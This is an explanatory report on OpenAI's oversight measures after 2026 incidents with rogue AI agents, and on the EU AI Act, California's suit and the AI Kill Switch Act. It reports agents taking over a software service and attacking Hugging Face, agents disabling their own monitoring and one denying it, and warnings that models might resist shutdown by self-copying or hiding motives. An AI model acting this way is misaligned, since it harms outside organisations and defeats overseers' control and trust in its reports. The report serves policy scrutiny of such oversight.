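When staff receive one of the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. On 27 June staff traced an alert to agents that were misusing the software service, but let the test continue. The new rule would require a pause in that situation if the alert counted as severe enough. On 19 July it would have required a pause by about 12:33 UTC, five hours before staff began stopping the runs. OpenAI also wants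 software to end an evaluation when nobody answers the alert.

The evidence that these measures work is encouraging, but most of it comes from OpenAI's own tests on the July transcripts. In preliminary experiments, a second model that reviews risky commands before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

News since then is mixed. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports the first disclosures under a framework that OpenAI set up in September. Later that month, *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post citing Axios, reported that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for a second time, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. A company that looks harder will find more incidents, so these numbers don't show that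 the safeguards are failing. The second pause at least suggests that OpenAI was willing to use its safeguards.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) is more troubling. It reports OpenAI's account that agents weakened internal monitoring systems while carrying out tasks, and that one agent then denied doing so. A 30-minute rule doesn't help if the alert never arrives. The most useful evidence would be the rate of such violations per thousand runs before and after August, which can't be calculated from a count of incidents alone.

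### The EU's powers and the research exemption

OpenAI chose all of these safeguards itself and could drop them. The EU's AI Act is the main law that might require something similar. It requires companies that build the most capable models to assess what harm those models could do and take steps to limit it. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, has been able to investigate suspected violations. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

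In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Anthropic was included because one of its models had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient. Constantin (*‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026) reports that the Commission's first requests to leading developers covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

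The Commission could open formal investigations in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission itself said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

It isn't clear that the Act covers the two incidents. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October argued that the Act therefore doesn't apply. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Both views have some support in the Act because, despite the exemption, its duties for the most powerful models mention risks that stem from their development as well as from their sale and use.

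If the lawyers are right, the law applies least to the runs that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved. The Commission may have a stronger case over GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The argument for the exemption is that developers find dangerous abilities by testing for them, and they might test less if every failed test could be an offence. But that argument is weaker once a test has damaged another company.

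### California's suit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued two OpenAI entities in San Francisco. The case relies on much older kinds of law than the AI Act, so it does not depend on how that act is interpreted. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, which is interference with rights shared by a whole community. The complaint accuses OpenAI of testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its safety.

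According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its inquiry by withholding details of the full set (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That may be true, but it doesn't address the charge about disclosure.

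California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe $400,000 between them, about what METR spent on model calls in its six-day investigation. A court might count differently, such as by the number of people misled. California has also asked the court to make OpenAI end the alleged practices and remove the nuisance. These orders probably matter more than the penalties, because a judge could turn them into binding rules on how the company tests its agents.

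### The AI Kill Switch Act

Neither case rests on a law requiring a developer to be able to turn its model off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would direct the Department of Homeland Security to require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to stop a model's inference, cut off users and shut the system down. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Lieu says no such law exists now.

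The requirement would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The system must also have taken more than $100 million of computing to develop. After a "covered incident", the company would have 15 days to report it, and the department could order a shutdown or a milder step. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to comply in the meantime. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million.

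The incidents the bill covers include a system interfering with its own shutdown, hiding its actions from a monitor, or gaining access to its own weights without permission. However, the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a structured test, so the incident might not have counted. The bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, but the bill sets no such condition for "other structured testing". One could still argue that activity on another company's servers no longer counts as testing.

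The 15-day reporting deadline also looks slow. OpenAI learned on 5 July that agents had taken over its software service, so a report filed at the deadline would have arrived on 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended.

Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who decides, what gets shut down and when that is justified. This bill specifies who decides but is much vaguer about when a shutdown is justified, because a "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case outside testing in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could cover an assistant that books the wrong kind of holiday. Under the bill, the government's response need only be proportionate.

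Semafor warns that models may resist shutdown by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch. The bill addresses this by having the government check, by audit or on-site inspection, that a company has carried out a shutdown order. But it doesn't require a register of running jobs, and without one an inspector would have to do the same search that OpenAI did in July.

The bill entered the House as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to the U.S. Congress record. The draft on its sponsor's website dates from 13 July, so the exception for testing was written before the public knew of the case that would challenge it. If the bill doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.
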